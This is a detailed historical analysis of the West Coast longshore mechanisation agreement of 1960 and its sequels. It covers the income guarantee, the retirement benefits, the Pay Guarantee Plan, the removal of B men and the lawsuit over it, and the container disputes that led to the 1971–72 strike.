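Winter, relying on Fairley, says that most of the opposition within the union came from veterans of the 1934 strike, although they stood to gain the most from the fund. They had learned to get everything possible out of an employer and wanted to delay mechanisation as long as they could. Carlsson instead emphasises opposition from younger men. He also quotes Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and writer, whose objection would have applied at any price. Hoffer said that his generation had no right to "sell for money" conditions it had inherited.

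Bridges told the veterans that waiting would weaken the union's position. Containers were already bypassing the rules on load limits, double handling and gang sizes, he argued, so the union should sell the rules while they still offered some protection. If he was right, the fund should be compared with what the union could have got later for weaker rules. Supporters also complained that critics counted only the losses. *The West Coast Longshore Contract*, a reply to Swados in Dissent, objected that he had criticised the plan without summarising what longshoremen gained from it.

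The main defence of the price is that nobody in 1960 could have known what the rules were worth, and the yearly figures give this considerable support. A half-share of the savings would have paid the union about $300,000 in 1961, when the fixed sum paid $5 million. The cumulative total from the fixed sum stayed above that from a half-share until some time in 1964. The growth in trade that increased the later savings was also hard to foresee. Carlsson attributes much of that growth to the Vietnam War. The union's members feared losing their jobs, so it had good reason to prefer money it could count on.

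Measurement was also difficult, and the PMA's own detailed study later failed because of it. But a contract could have used a crude index, such as the tons-per-hour figure that the PMA continued to publish. The two sides could have agreed on a minimum payment that rose if tons per hour passed a certain level, or they could have reviewed the price after two or three years. Uncertainty about the value better explains why the union wanted a guaranteed sum than why it accepted one that could not increase.

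The uncertainty had also lessened by July 1966, when the two sides renewed the agreement. Keesling puts the labour savings for the whole of 1966 at about $63 million. The employers' annual payment to the fund rose from $5 million to $6.9 million. The longshoremen took more of the gain as wages this time, and Keesling calls their rise of 90 cents an hour the largest in the industry's history.

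## The income guarantee and the retirement payments

The October 1960 memorandum only outlined the income guarantee and the retirement, disability and death benefits that the employers' $29 million was to pay for. A supplement of November 1961, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics summarises, set out the rules for claiming them.

### How the guarantee worked

The Pacific Maritime Association's memorandum promised A men pay for "a specified number of hours" a week and left the number blank. The supplement set it at 140 hours over four weeks, or 35 a week. What counted was the average for a whole group of longshoremen in a port, so one man's bad month gave him no claim. If the average fell below 140 because of labour-saving devices or changed work practices, each eligible man was due:

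(140 − group's average hours) × $2.857

A worker could get at most $400 for the four weeks. If the group averaged 126 hours, for example, the benefit was 14 × $2.857, or $40 ($10 a week). The fund then deducted any earnings from other jobs and any unemployment insurance.

The use of a group average kept a man from creating a claim by turning down work. The supplement also set six conditions. A claimant must have:

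- been fully registered for at least three years
- worked enough that year to qualify for two weeks' vacation
- been available for work, without refusing any or joining an illegal strike
- had at least 30 hours of work in each of eight of the past 12 weeks
- worked at least 93 per cent of the group's average hours
- earned no more than $4,800 over the previous 48 weeks.

The earnings limit of $4,800 was equivalent to 35 hours a week at the basic rate of $2.857, but a longshoreman could reach it by averaging only about 31 hours. This was because an ordinary eight-hour shift paid six hours at the basic rate and two at time and a half, which came to nine hours' pay. A man who had averaged 34 hours a week for most of a year had therefore earned too much to claim, even though he had worked fewer hours than the guarantee.

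As written, the guarantee suited a slow, moderate decline in work much better than a sudden one. A claimant needed a long spell of reduced work, but he also needed 30 hours of work in most of the recent weeks. If work in a port had collapsed to 20 hours a week for three months, hardly anyone would have met the second condition, unless the fund credited them with hours they had not worked. The trustees could change these limits and might have done so in a crisis.

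### Why the cause was hard to establish

The guarantee did not cover "a drop in tonnage due to a decline in economic activity". The employers were paying for the effects of changes they had bought and did not want to insure the men against recessions as well.

The two causes are difficult to separate in practice. The hours of work in a port depend on how much cargo arrives and how many hours each ton takes. Both can change in the same month, and a man who is short of work cannot tell from his pay which one reduced his hours.

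The two sides tried to solve this with a "decline adjustment factor", calculated separately for each port. It divided the port's average annual tonnage in 1959 and 1960 by its tonnage in the past 12 months. If the result was more than one, the fund multiplied a man's earnings by it before applying the $4,800 limit. (A footnote in the Bureau's chronology calls this a downward adjustment, but a factor above one must raise the earnings figure.)

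Suppose a port's tonnage fell from 1 million tons to 800,000, giving a factor of 1.25. A man who had earned $4,200 would be treated as if he had earned $5,250, which would put him over the limit and in effect attribute his loss to trade. A man who had earned $3,800 would be treated as if he had earned $4,750 and could claim the whole benefit, even though part of his loss also came from trade. The formula therefore worked as a cut-off and did not divide a loss between its causes.

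The formula could also count a fall in tonnage caused by technology as a decline in trade. For example, a port would lose tonnage if a shipping line moved its cargo to another port with better equipment.

Employers saved about 7.5 million hours of work in 1965, but these savings entitled no one to a payment under the guarantee, because growing trade had kept average hours above the guaranteed level. The guarantee protected a minimum amount of work but did not compensate the men for the extra work that growth would have brought under the old methods.

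### The $13 million that nobody claimed

The guarantee never paid out. According to Keesling, average hours stayed above 35 a week for the full five and a half years, and by June 1966 the account held $13 million.

The union's caucus considered what to do with the unspent money in April 1966. On 30 December, 8,726 A men received about $1,223 each, roughly 12 weeks of guaranteed pay at the 1961 rate. The payments totalled $10.7 million. The fund also covered fully registered marine clerks, who probably received most of the rest. Only men who had been registered in June 1960 and were still on the rolls on 1 July 1966 got a share, so a man who retired in 1965 received none of this money.

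Growth in trade had protected the men, so this does not prove that the guarantee was sound. The guarantee was also fairly small. Its $2 million a year would have covered an average shortfall of about 80 minutes of work a week for 10,000 men. The accumulated $13 million would have supported the same number with no work for 13 weeks. A modest decline lasting several years, or a severe one lasting several months, would have used up the money.

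The 1966 renewal dropped the wage guarantee for men out of work, and, as Keesling puts it, "no one was guaranteed a job". The men gave up the guarantee before containers arrived in volume. No one had claimed it in five years, so it may well have looked like an expensive precaution.

### Payments for leaving

The retirement payments required no proof that technology had cost a man anything. He qualified through his age and his record of service.

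| Benefit, 1961 terms | Amount | Main service requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement at 65 or later | $7,920 lump sum | 25 years by age 65 |
| Voluntary retirement between 62 and 65 | $220 a month for 36 months | 25 of the past 35 years, with the last nine fully registered |
| Compulsory early retirement | $220 a month for 36 months, plus $100 a month until 65 | 22 of the past 32 years at age 62, and one more year of service for each year of age up to 65 |
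| Total and permanent disability | $2,640, plus $528 for each year of service beyond 15, up to $7,920 | 15 of the past 18 years, with the last nine fully registered |
| Death before retirement | $2,640, plus $472 for each year of service beyond 15, up to $5,000 | Five of the past eight years |

The vested benefit was $7,920, whether a man took it as a lump sum at 65 or in monthly payments from 62. The ordinary pension, which was $115 a month from 1961 to 1965, did not start until 65, so the fund paid a man who retired at 62 almost twice that amount each month for the three years in between.

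Compulsory early retirement let the employers and the union shrink the workforce faster than attrition would, without breaking the promise of no layoffs. Both sides had to agree to use it, and if they could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. A man forced out at 62 would have received $320 a month, or $11,520 by the time he was 65. This included an extra $100 a month because he had not chosen to go. Even with these generous payments, he might have felt much as if he had been laid off.

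If a man died before collecting all he was due and had not named a beneficiary, the remaining money went first to the woman who had shared his home for the past three years, "regardless of natural or legal relationship", and then to children and other dependants.

### The 1966 bonus and the choice at 62

The 1966 renewal raised the vested benefit to $13,000 after 25 years of service. A man could take it all at once, or as $270.84 a month for four years or $216.67 a month for five. The maximum disability benefit also rose to $13,000. The pension went up from $165 to $235 a month and now began at 63.

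The increase rewarded men who had put off retiring. Keesling notes that a man who qualified under the old terms but kept working until 1 July 1966 gained $5,080. He would usually have received the $1,223 from the unspent guarantee as well. Others might reasonably have decided to hold out for the next contract, so under the new terms the fund deducted $83.33 for each month that a qualified man kept working, up to $3,000 after three years. Keesling dates the deduction from the day a man qualified for the full benefit, but the Bureau's more detailed table shows that it did not begin until he was 63.

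A man who turned 62 in July 1966 might have had 25 years of service. The basic wage had just risen to $3.88 an hour, and working 35 hours a week on ordinary day shifts would earn him about $662 a month. The table compares his income up to age 66 if he left at each of three ages, ignoring tax and later wage rises.

| Age at leaving | Wages from 62 to 66 | Vested benefit | Pension from 63 to 66 | Total |
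|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | $0 | $13,000 | $8,500 | $21,500 |
| 63 | $7,900 | $13,000 | $8,500 | $29,400 |
| 66 | $31,800 | $10,000 | $0 | $41,800 |

A worker who retired at 62 instead of 63 gave up a year's wages and gained only a year of rest and earlier use of the $13,000. Unless he was worn out, he had good reason to work until 63.

After that the choice between working and retiring was closer. Each extra month of work brought in $662 in wages but cost him $235 in pension and $83 in deductions. He kept $344, about half of what he earned, for doing heavy work in his mid-sixties. The deduction reached its limit at 66, so from then until compulsory retirement at 68 he lost only the pension by continuing to work.

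A bonus based on age and service pays a man to leave even if his port still needs him. The employers were already worried about having too few men before they raised the bonus. In 1965 they proposed changes to days off and vacations to secure a full workforce, and that year's settlement made longshoremen with second jobs choose between those jobs and the docks. The larger bonus then encouraged experienced men to retire in 1966, when longshoremen worked 26.7 million hours, the most in any year of Keesling's series from 1960 to 1977.

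### The retirement fund runs out

The employers paid $6.9 million a year into the new fund, or $34.5 million over five years. That was enough for about 2,650 full retirement benefits, before any payments for disability or death. By July 1970 the two sides could see that the money would run out before the contract ended in June 1971.

Every man who qualified for the vested benefit and wanted it was asked to commit in writing to leaving by 1 July 1971. The deadline for committing was 1 March, later extended to 1 June. The trustees could then work out how much money would remain for everyone else.

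Disabled men and widows bore most of the uncertainty. The fund deferred disability claims received from 17 May 1970 onwards and planned to pay what it could afford in two instalments, in July 1971 and June 1972. Applicants now had to qualify for federal disability benefits and have two doctors certify that they could no longer do longshore work. For deaths after 17 May, only widows could claim, and they also had to wait until July 1971 for a share of the remaining money.

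The union put the final shortfall at about $890,000. The employers agreed to cover it in the 1972 settlement, so people with claims outstanding at the start of that year eventually received the full amount. The 1966 contract had fixed the employers' contributions, so the extra money depended on a new round of bargaining.

The 1972 contract put the money for retirement into the pension instead. A man with 25 years of service could retire at 62 on $350 a month, plus $150 a month until he was 65. He could also retire as early as 59 on a smaller pension.

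### The Pay Guarantee Plan

The 1972 contract, which followed a 134-day strike, also brought back a guaranteed income. The new Pay Guarantee Plan set the guarantee at 36 hours' pay a week at the basic rate for A men and 18 hours' for B men. It dropped the requirement that machines be the cause of a man's shortage of work, which had complicated the 1961 version, so it also covered shortages caused by a decline in trade.

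The employers' liability was limited to $5.2 million a year. The Pay Board, which enforced federal wage controls, then restricted the first year's cost to 9.9 cents per hour worked, or only about $1.6 million on the longshore hours of 1972. Any cost above that could come out of the next year's wage increase, so the men might have paid for part of their own guarantee.

At first a man could claim only if his paid hours were at least 80 per cent of the average for his class in his local. A new contract in June 1973 replaced this test with one of availability, and raised the employers' contribution to $6 million a year. The Bureau's 1974 supplement, *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, sets out the revised procedure:

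1. List the eligible men who were available for work from Monday to Friday. Leave out "steady men", who worked regularly for one employer under a separate guarantee, and men of 62 or over who could already retire on a full pension.
2. Multiply the basic hourly rate by 36 for each A man and by 18 for each B man.
3. Subtract what the man earned that week, including overtime and state unemployment benefit. The remainder is his claim.
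4. Add up the claims. If they come to no more than 1/52 of the year's money, pay them in full. Otherwise, cut every payment by the same percentage.
5. After 13 weeks, compare the total paid with 13/52 of the year's money. Use anything left over to repay men whose payments were cut, then to raise B men's guarantee towards 24 hours.

One week's share (1/52) of $6 million a year was $115,385. The basic rate from 30 June 1973 was $5.50 an hour, so the guarantee was $198 a week for an A man and $99 for a B man. Suppose 1,500 A men each earned $110 in one week and 400 B men each earned $44.

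| | A men | B men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number claiming | 1,500 | 400 | 1,900 |
| Claim per man | $88 | $55 | |
| Total claims | $132,000 | $22,000 | $154,000 |
| Payment per man, at 74.9 per cent | $65.93 | $41.21 | |
| Total paid | $98,901 | $16,484 | $115,385 |

Each A man ends the week with $175.93 instead of $198, and each B man with $85.21 instead of $99. The total shortfall for all the men is $38,615.

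Whether they get this back depends on the other 12 weeks. If claims in those weeks averaged $112,000, the plan would have paid out $1,459,385 by the review, against an allowance of $1.5 million. The remaining $40,615 would repay the cuts in full and leave $2,000 for the B men. But if claims stayed at $154,000 a week, nothing would be left over and the cuts would be permanent.

The weekly money was enough to pay the full guarantee to only 583 A men with no earnings, while the 1973 contract covered 13,000 dockworkers. The plan could therefore support a few hundred idle men, or top up the pay of several thousand who were a few hours short, but it could not replace the income of a large part of the workforce.

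According to Keesling, the plan could also lose $115,385, a full week's funding, for each week the union was in breach of the contract.

A new contract in 1975 let unspent money carry over from one week to the next, so men no longer had to wait for the 13-week review to benefit from it. It also required men in ports with very little work to accept a transfer or lose the guarantee. The ILWU's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* (1999) still included the plan, and counted guarantee payments towards a man's health cover and pension when he needed them to qualify.

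### Comparing the payments

The vested benefit was the easiest for the men to claim. Hiring hall and payroll records showed who had 25 years of service, and no one had to explain why work was scarce. The Pay Guarantee Plan required more checking, but only of earnings and availability. The 1961 guarantee was by far the hardest to claim, because it depended on a group average and the reason work was scarce, as well as on a man's own record.

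The employers had a ceiling on their costs in every case. They were probably safest under the Pay Guarantee Plan, because the Bureau describes their liability in 1972 as contingent, meaning they owed money only if there were claims to meet. The earlier guarantee's strict test of cause had saved them nothing in the 1960s, because they paid into it every year and the men received the whole balance when nobody qualified.

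Heavy demand exposed a weakness in both the retirement fund and the Pay Guarantee Plan. The retirement fund promised each man a fixed sum from a limited pot, so early claimants received the full amount, while later ones faced delays and didn't know how much they would get. The Pay Guarantee Plan spread a shortage evenly and immediately, so everyone received less but knew how much to expect.

The plan was also more likely to face a rush of claims. Men reach 62 in different years, and the trustees can estimate from the register how many will do so each year. But a new machine or a slump in trade can leave thousands of men short of work in the same week, when a weekly limit does the most harm. The union understood this risk. Keesling reports that in the 1971 talks the employers wanted a ceiling of $6 million a year and the ILWU refused any ceiling. It settled for $5.2 million, and by 1975 had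 raised the limit to $10.5 million for the first year of the new contract and $9 million for each of the next two.

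## Who was protected and who was left out

The 1960 memorandum has no clause that explicitly forbids layoffs. The Pacific Maritime Association's text promises pay and benefits to "all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks, minus attrition". The 1959 trial contract made a similar promise. Most men had no permanent employer, so a man short of work stayed on the register and waited in the hall for his turn. He lost his job only if he came off the register, and employers could not remove him unless the union agreed or an arbitrator ruled against him.

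The word "present" limited the promise to men who were already A men in 1960. The phrase "minus attrition" allowed their number to fall, because nobody had a right to the place of a man who died or retired. According to Lim's doctoral thesis, *Automation and San Francisco Class “B” Longshoremen* (2015), which is based on union records and interviews with the men, about 1,600 West Coast longshoremen retired and 400 died between 1960 and mid-1963, leaving 10,686 A men.

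To make this work, the union and the employers had to control who joined the register. In San Francisco, the union's members had in practice decided this. In 1958 the union's top officers moved the decision to a coastwide committee that they shared with the employers. The officers were negotiating a fund for A men, and every new A man would be another possible claimant.

### What each class received

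The A men averaged 50 years old, and employers still needed strong men in the holds. In 1958 and 1959 the union and employers recruited more than a thousand B men, 743 of them in San Francisco. Weir, one of the 743, wrote that this put regular non-union men on the docks for the first time since 1934. That is an overstatement, because San Francisco had used permit men before, but the permit men had usually expected promotion after about six months. The union told the new B men to expect promotion within a year, but its negotiators had privately agreed with the employers to freeze promotions.

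| | A men | B men | Casuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call on work | First, with a choice of jobs | Second, taking whatever job the dispatcher assigned | Last, by the day |
| Required availability | Enough to work 800 hours a year | 70 per cent of every 30-day period, even if there was no work | None |
| 1960 fund and no-layoff promise | Yes, if fully registered in 1960 | No | No |
| Vote on the agreement | Yes | No | No |
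| Health and other fringe benefits | Yes | Some, depending on hours worked | No |

B men paid a share of the hiring hall's costs but could not join the union, though after their first year they could watch its meetings from the balcony. They earned an average of $3,988 in 1960, about two-thirds of what A men had earned the year before. Even after promotion, B men were left out of the fund. Those who became A men in 1963 got no share of the unspent income guarantee in 1966.

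The union's members ratified the agreement by 7,882 votes to 3,695, so just under a third of the votes were against it, not the "more than a third" that Carlsson gives. There were about 2,000 B men on the coast, so the agreement would have passed even if all of them had voted against it. But the negotiators did not need the consent of the B men, who did most of the work in the holds, where larger loads and smaller gangs mattered most.

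### How B men and casuals absorbed falls in work

The order of dispatch protected A men automatically. Suppose employers want 1,000 men on Monday and 800 on Tuesday, and that 700 A men and 250 B men are available on both days. On Monday all of them work, and 50 casuals also get jobs. On Tuesday there is a fifth less work, but all 700 A men still get jobs, while only 100 B men and no casuals do.

Charles Johnson, a San Francisco B man, recalled that in his first year he reported every morning but got one day's work a week, and sometimes none. The rules also barred B men from taking another full-time job. Demand for casuals varied even more. San Francisco's local called in 840 of them in January 1965, 483 in February, 1,278 in March and 262 in April.

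Longshore hours on the coast fell by 11 per cent between 1960 and 1962. By the end of 1962 about 200 of San Francisco's 743 B men had left. No one had laid them off, but they had to be available most days and often went home unpaid, so they had good reason to quit.

About 60 per cent of the 743 were black, and Lim estimates that black men made up over 70 per cent of those who remained. These estimates imply that roughly half of the other B men quit, compared with about a tenth of the black men. Lim attributes the difference to black men having fewer alternatives. Their national unemployment rate was about twice that of white men, and employers in the Bay Area kept many of them in low-paid work.

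Johnson said bosses shouted at him for not knowing a job nobody had taught him, and that it was "like going back to the slavery time". Of 35 B men who answered a questionnaire in 1964, half had been injured at work, though the sample is small and the men were in a dispute with the union. Fairley, the union's research director at the time, accepted that accident rates rose in 1960 and 1961, but blamed the B men's inexperience and lack of training rather than faster work.

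### The 82 men removed in 1963

San Francisco's B men elected three representatives, including Weir, to take their complaints to the local's executive board. According to Weir, the board stopped admitting them after two or three meetings. The local wanted to promote about 160 B men to replace A men who had died or retired, but the coastwide committee refused.

By early 1963 employers were short of labour, and the two sides agreed to lift the freeze. They would promote most of the B men and remove the rest from the industry. The Ninth Circuit's *George R. Williams et al., Plaintiffs-appellants, v. Pacific Maritime Association et al* (1980), the appeal ruling that eventually ended the removed men's lawsuit, lists the standards. A man failed if he had any of the following on his record:

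- ten or more hours of "chiseling", which meant under-reporting his past hours, since the hall sent out the men with the fewest hours first
- eight or more late payments towards the hall's costs, or six with another blemish
- availability below 70 per cent in any 30-day period
- one upheld complaint from an employer about drunkenness or theft.

The committee applied these standards to four years of past conduct. On 17 June it promoted 448 men and removed the others. After corrections and appeals, 82 remained off the register. Many had already paid a fine or served a suspension for the same offence. Willie Hurst, who said he never drank, had served a 30-day suspension with the rest of his gang because one of its members was drunk.

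In July the local's members voted to promote every man on appeal whose only fault was late payment or chiseling. The union's bulletin reported that the employers refused to consider the proposal. In October the port took on more than 700 new B men.

Many of the 82 believed that the union and employers were getting rid of outspoken men. Several remembered arguments with bosses or officials, and Weir had circulated an article attacking the 1960 agreement. These recollections don't prove that this was the motive, especially since others in the group described themselves as quiet.

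The removed men's committee reported that 85 per cent of the removed men belonged to minorities, and that nearly all of these were black. The union said that 70 per cent of the promoted men were black. These figures imply that about 18 per cent of black B men lost their places, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. The committee did not allege racial discrimination, and the union cited the promotions in its defence. Lim emphasises structure more than intent, arguing that the B class was mostly black, that its members faced stricter rules than A men, and that black men who lost their places had more trouble finding other good jobs.

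### The lawsuit

Fifty-one of the men sued in April 1964, arguing that the union had breached its duty of fair representation. This duty requires a union with exclusive bargaining rights to act fairly towards everyone it represents, including workers who cannot join it.

A district court dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit's *George R. Williams et al., Appellants, v. Pacific Maritime Association et al* (1967) reversed the dismissal and sent it back for trial. The judges noted that the new standards dealt only with promotion and did not authorise anyone's removal. They also thought Weir's sworn statement, which described false charges and officials who would not hear him, was enough by itself to let the case continue.

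The trial judge found for the union and the employers in 1976, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 1980. It held that a union may favour one class of workers over another if it acts in good faith and not arbitrarily. The offences had all counted as misconduct when the men committed them, and the application forms had warned that later rules might apply. More than 80 per cent of the B men had met the standards. The court acknowledged that the results were "harsh" but said the necessities behind them were harsh too.

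The port's own figures give little support to the court's claim that mechanisation required fewer but more skilled men. San Francisco employers had reported a shortage of 8,762 gang-days in 1962, and within four months of the removals they were training hundreds of beginners. The court's other reason, that employers and the union could choose men with reliable records, is stronger, but it does not explain why a man who was not good enough for promotion could not remain a B man.

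### Weir's critique

Weir objected to the agreement over the loss of working partnerships as well as his own removal. Most sacks and crates were too heavy for one man, so longshoremen worked in pairs. Partners looked for jobs together, agreed how to stow each piece, watched for danger, and might spend twelve hours a day together. Weir compared the bond to marriage. Containers replaced much of this work with solitary jobs operating machines.

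He also mourned the equal sharing of work through the hall, which the 1966 renewal weakened by letting employers hire steady workers. He thought the A and B classes divided the men where they had been strongest, in the hold, where stoppages had usually begun. After 1960 most of the men there were B men, who could lose their places for small offences, while the older A men worked on deck or on the dock.

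Some of what Weir missed had never been open to everyone. He told an interviewer that he was probably the first white man on the San Francisco docks to take a black partner, Bill Edwards, although black men had worked there in large numbers since the Second World War. The hiring hall had equalised work only within each class, and in the 1930s unregistered men got very little work.

Casuals' share of West Coast hours was below 10 per cent until 1968, then rose to 13 per cent that year and 16 per cent in 1969. Weir called casuals the first complete victims of automation and dated the loss of longshore jobs from the early 1960s, which is too early for casuals. Employers could easily have dropped them but kept using them while trade was growing.

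His argument about the divided workforce has better support, some of it from Fairley. Lim reports Fairley's view that many contract breaches went unchallenged because B men were reluctant to anger the employers who would help decide their promotion. Union stewards, who normally reported breaches, seldom worked in B men's gangs.

### Fairley's defence

Fairley took part in the 1960 negotiations and published a history of the agreement in 1979. Air Freight News quotes his conclusion that "no one has been laid off, earnings have risen", and that longshoremen had "a unique degree of lifetime security". Average earnings for A men, not adjusted for inflation, rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977. The number of registered longshoremen on the West Coast fell by 10 per cent between 1960 and 1970, while the number on the East and Gulf coasts fell by 35 per cent.

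The promise held for A men. Weir conceded that automation had put no registered West Coast longshoreman out of the industry. The 82 were partly registered, but the committee removed them for breaking rules, so they are not a clear exception.

The claim of "lifetime security" is more doubtful. In the later 1970s, men without steady jobs in the four largest ports kept their places on the register, but according to Weir they were lucky to average three days' work a week. Their cheques from the Pay Guarantee Plan fell as low as 58 per cent of the guaranteed amount, so registration no longer ensured a full week's pay.

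The promotions also count in the agreement's favour. About 60 per cent of San Francisco's original 743 B men became A men in 1963. The port recruited almost 3,000 B men in all between 1959 and 1969, and many of the later recruits moved up too. But the first group waited four years for promotion, and men hired in 1963 waited nearly five, after the employers forced the local to cancel promotions it had made in 1967. In the talks over those promotions, the employers wanted to keep a quarter of the workforce as B men, which suggests they valued the class as a permanent reserve and not only as a route to full registration.

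### People with no seat at the table

Attrition protects current workers by not hiring new ones. In April 1963 San Francisco's local placed one small newspaper advertisement for B men and received 9,700 applications by the end of the month, about 13 for each man it took on. Weir dates the end of new recruitment to the late 1960s. After that, similar applicants had no register to apply to and no claim on any fund, because they had never held the jobs.

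Many of them would have been longshoremen's relatives, since the work often passed from father to son. A closed register also preserved earlier exclusions. Weir writes that the country's first regular longshorewoman got her place in 1979 by claiming her dead father's job under a clause in the Los Angeles contract.

US dock jobs fell from 80,000 in 1967 to 11,400 in 1986, according to Talley's *Port Dockworkers*. Most of that fall would probably have happened without the agreement, but it paid only men registered on the West Coast in 1960. A longshoreman from Hilo, in Hawaii, told Weir that he was in the first group let go there in 1958 and received $850 to move his family to a West Coast port. The workforce in Hilo had since dropped from 370 to 35.

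Neighbourhoods near the old piers had no claim either. Fortune (2017) cites experts who estimated that close to 90 per cent of dockworkers in some urban ports, including San Francisco, lost their jobs within 15 years of the container's arrival. For San Francisco, this figure is plausible for jobs lost at the city's piers, but not for registered men put out of work. Much of the cargo moved across the bay to Oakland, the world's second-largest container port by tonnage in 1969. The San Francisco local covered Oakland too, so its members could follow the work. It was harder for cafés and other businesses near the piers to move, and churches and civil rights groups in black neighbourhoods depended partly on longshoremen's money. In the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023), people in the industry still feared that more automation would harm the communities around the harbour.

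## Containers, the 1966 renewal and the strike of 1971–72

The *Hawaiian Citizen*, the first ship to sail the Pacific carrying only containers, was in service by April 1960, six months before the agreement was signed, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Update* (1999). Container cargo through the West Coast ports grew from about 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970, according to figures Air Freight News takes from Fairley's history of the agreement.

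A shipper could pack a container at a factory and leave it closed until it reached the customer, so nobody had to handle the separate pieces on the dock or in the hold. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* puts the longshore work on one ship at 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 afterwards. Longshoremen therefore no longer handled much of the cargo that the old work rules had governed.

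### The 1966 renewal

The two sides agreed on a five-year renewal on 2 July 1966. The employers promised $34.5 million for retirement, disability and death benefits, and the new contract dropped the income guarantee. Wages rose by 90 cents an hour in stages. The basic rate was $3.88 in July 1966 and only $4.28 when the contract expired in 1971.

In return, the union loosened the manning rules again. Keesling lists the changes to the nine-man gang of 1960:

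- An employer could drop a gang boss who did not or could not supervise.
- Skilled deck men, "when required", replaced the fixed pair of winch driver and hatch tender.
- Two of the four holdmen had to be skilled machine operators.
- Extra men for hand work were due only when the gang handled cargo piece by piece.

A gang of nine could shrink to seven if one deck man was enough. Imbagliazzo, who became a B man in Los Angeles that June, recalls in *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!* that an employer who put a forklift in the hold no longer had to bring in another man to drive it. Employers could also move skilled men wherever they needed them, and a man who refused comparable work lost his skilled rating and his chance of promotion. The union's caucus recommended the contract by 52 votes to 30, and the members approved it in August.

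The employers had again agreed to pay a fixed sum for the changes. By Keesling's method, the hours they saved in 1970, compared with the 1960 rate of work, were worth about $190 million. Their payment to the fund that year was still $6.9 million.

### Less work, unevenly shared

Growing trade hid the effect on jobs for about three years. In 1970 tonnage stopped growing, and hours fell by 19 per cent in a single year.

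| Year | Weighted cargo, million tons | Longshore hours, million |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 |
| 1969 | 39.7 | 24.3 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 |
| 1973 | 46.1 | 15.7 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 |

Trade soon recovered but hours did not. Between 1969 and 1977 tonnage grew by 42 per cent, while output per hour nearly tripled.

Men who got their jobs through the hiring hall lost more than these totals suggest, because employers were taking skilled men out of the rotation. Section 9.43 of the contract let a company employ skilled "steady men" regularly instead of ordering them from the hall each day. Companies wanted them because a man who worked at one terminal got to know its expensive equipment.

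Suppose 100 men share 400 days of work a week, so each gets four days. If companies take on 20 of them for six days each, the other 80 share 280 days and get three and a half. If the work then falls by a fifth, to 320 days, the steady men can keep their six days while everyone else drops to two and a half.

Something like this seems to have happened. Richard Boyden, in a hostile 1972 account republished by FoundSF, wrote that most men in the hall were down to three days a week while steady men worked long hours for high pay. He also thought steady men weakened the union. Stopping work on one ship had been effective because employers could get labour only from the hall, whose men would not replace the strikers. Imbagliazzo dates Section 9.43 to 1960, but Boyden says it came into wide use in the five years before the strike. In San Francisco employers extended it to men who drove winches and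 forklifts, and longshoremen in other ports feared the same would happen there.

### Who should pack the containers

Packing a container is similar to building a load on a pallet, but it can be done away from the dock. Small consignments that shared a container often went through inland freight stations, where many of the workers were Teamsters. The longshoremen did not control hiring at these stations, but they could refuse to load the containers onto a ship.

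The union used this power to get a supplementary agreement in August 1969. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agreement allowed containers other than factory loads to be loaded only if ILWU members packed and unpacked them. It also required this work to move to freight stations on or beside the docks, and barred PMA members from signing new contracts with outside packers. *California Cartage Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (Silberman, 1987), an appeals court opinion on the dispute, says the rule applied within 50 miles of a port.

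Even if the employers had followed this agreement fully, longshoremen would have recovered only a small part of the lost work. Containers packed where the goods originated were exempt and made up the vast majority of those the ILWU handled. The new freight stations also drew most of their labour from unregistered warehousemen, casuals and members of other unions. The labour board attributed this to a decline in the number of registered longshoremen.

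In April 1971 longshoremen in the Bay Area refused to handle containers that other workers had packed. In June the ILWU told its members not to load or unload containers from California Cartage, a company near Los Angeles that employed Teamsters. The company filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, and the case was still going 16 years later.

### From the first demands to the injunction

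The union's caucus met in October 1970, earlier than usual, and considered a report from a committee that had studied container work in Atlantic ports. In November the union asked for a rise of $1 an hour in each of two years, a guarantee of 40 hours' work or pay a week, a $500 monthly pension, ten paid holidays and the right to all waterfront work. *Strike of 1971* (1972), the Pacific Maritime Association's chronological record of the talks, notes that the employers thought the guarantee was the most important item.

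The employers' first offer, in April 1971, did not give the union the job security it wanted. In June its members voted by 9,317 to 343 to strike. The employers then offered A men a 35-hour guarantee, but the two sides were still far from agreement when the contract expired. On 1 July about 15,000 longshoremen stopped work, closing ports along the whole coast.

Bargaining did not resume until 25 August, ten days after President Nixon imposed controls on wages and prices. By early October the two sides had agreed on a two-year contract, a first-year pay rise of 72 cents, pensions, and a guarantee of 36 hours for A men and 18 for B men. They still disagreed about gang sizes, steady men, containers and the limit on the guarantee's cost.

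On 1 October the ILA struck on the East and Gulf coasts. Nixon had doubted that a West Coast strike alone would justify an injunction, but now he used the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets a president seek a court order suspending a strike for 80 days. A judge issued a temporary order on 6 October, and most ports reopened on 9 October.

In Los Angeles, steady men refused to return to their regular companies and demanded jobs through the hall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says the dispute concerned a pool of about 300 men, while Boyden says 350 of 400 refused. The employers would not work ships whose steady men had failed to report. On 4 November a federal judge found the PMA, some of its members and two union locals in contempt, and ordered the steady men back to work and the employers to stop refusing gangs.

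The Taft-Hartley Act also required a vote on the employers' last offer. The longshoremen rejected it by 10,072 to 746. The injunction expired on Christmas Day, but the union extended the truce until 17 January while Bridges looked for allies. The ILA turned him down. The Teamsters' president agreed with him on how to divide container work, and reportedly on a future merger, which the ILWU later put off because of opposition from its members. The agreement on containers helped because the employers had argued that freight companies' contracts with the Teamsters prevented them from accepting the ILWU's claims.

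The union also lost some leverage by waiting. According to Boyden, 230 ships were in West Coast ports on 23 December, but only 47 when the strike resumed. The ILWU also had no strike fund, so its members kept loading military cargo and shared the pay, which gave the largest American lines profitable work. Canadian members of the union, under separate contracts, handled cargo that shippers had diverted to British Columbia. Keesling reports that 46 American ships and 203 foreign ones were idle at the peak of the strike. This fits Boyden's claim that the biggest American lines escaped much of the damage, though it does not prove it.

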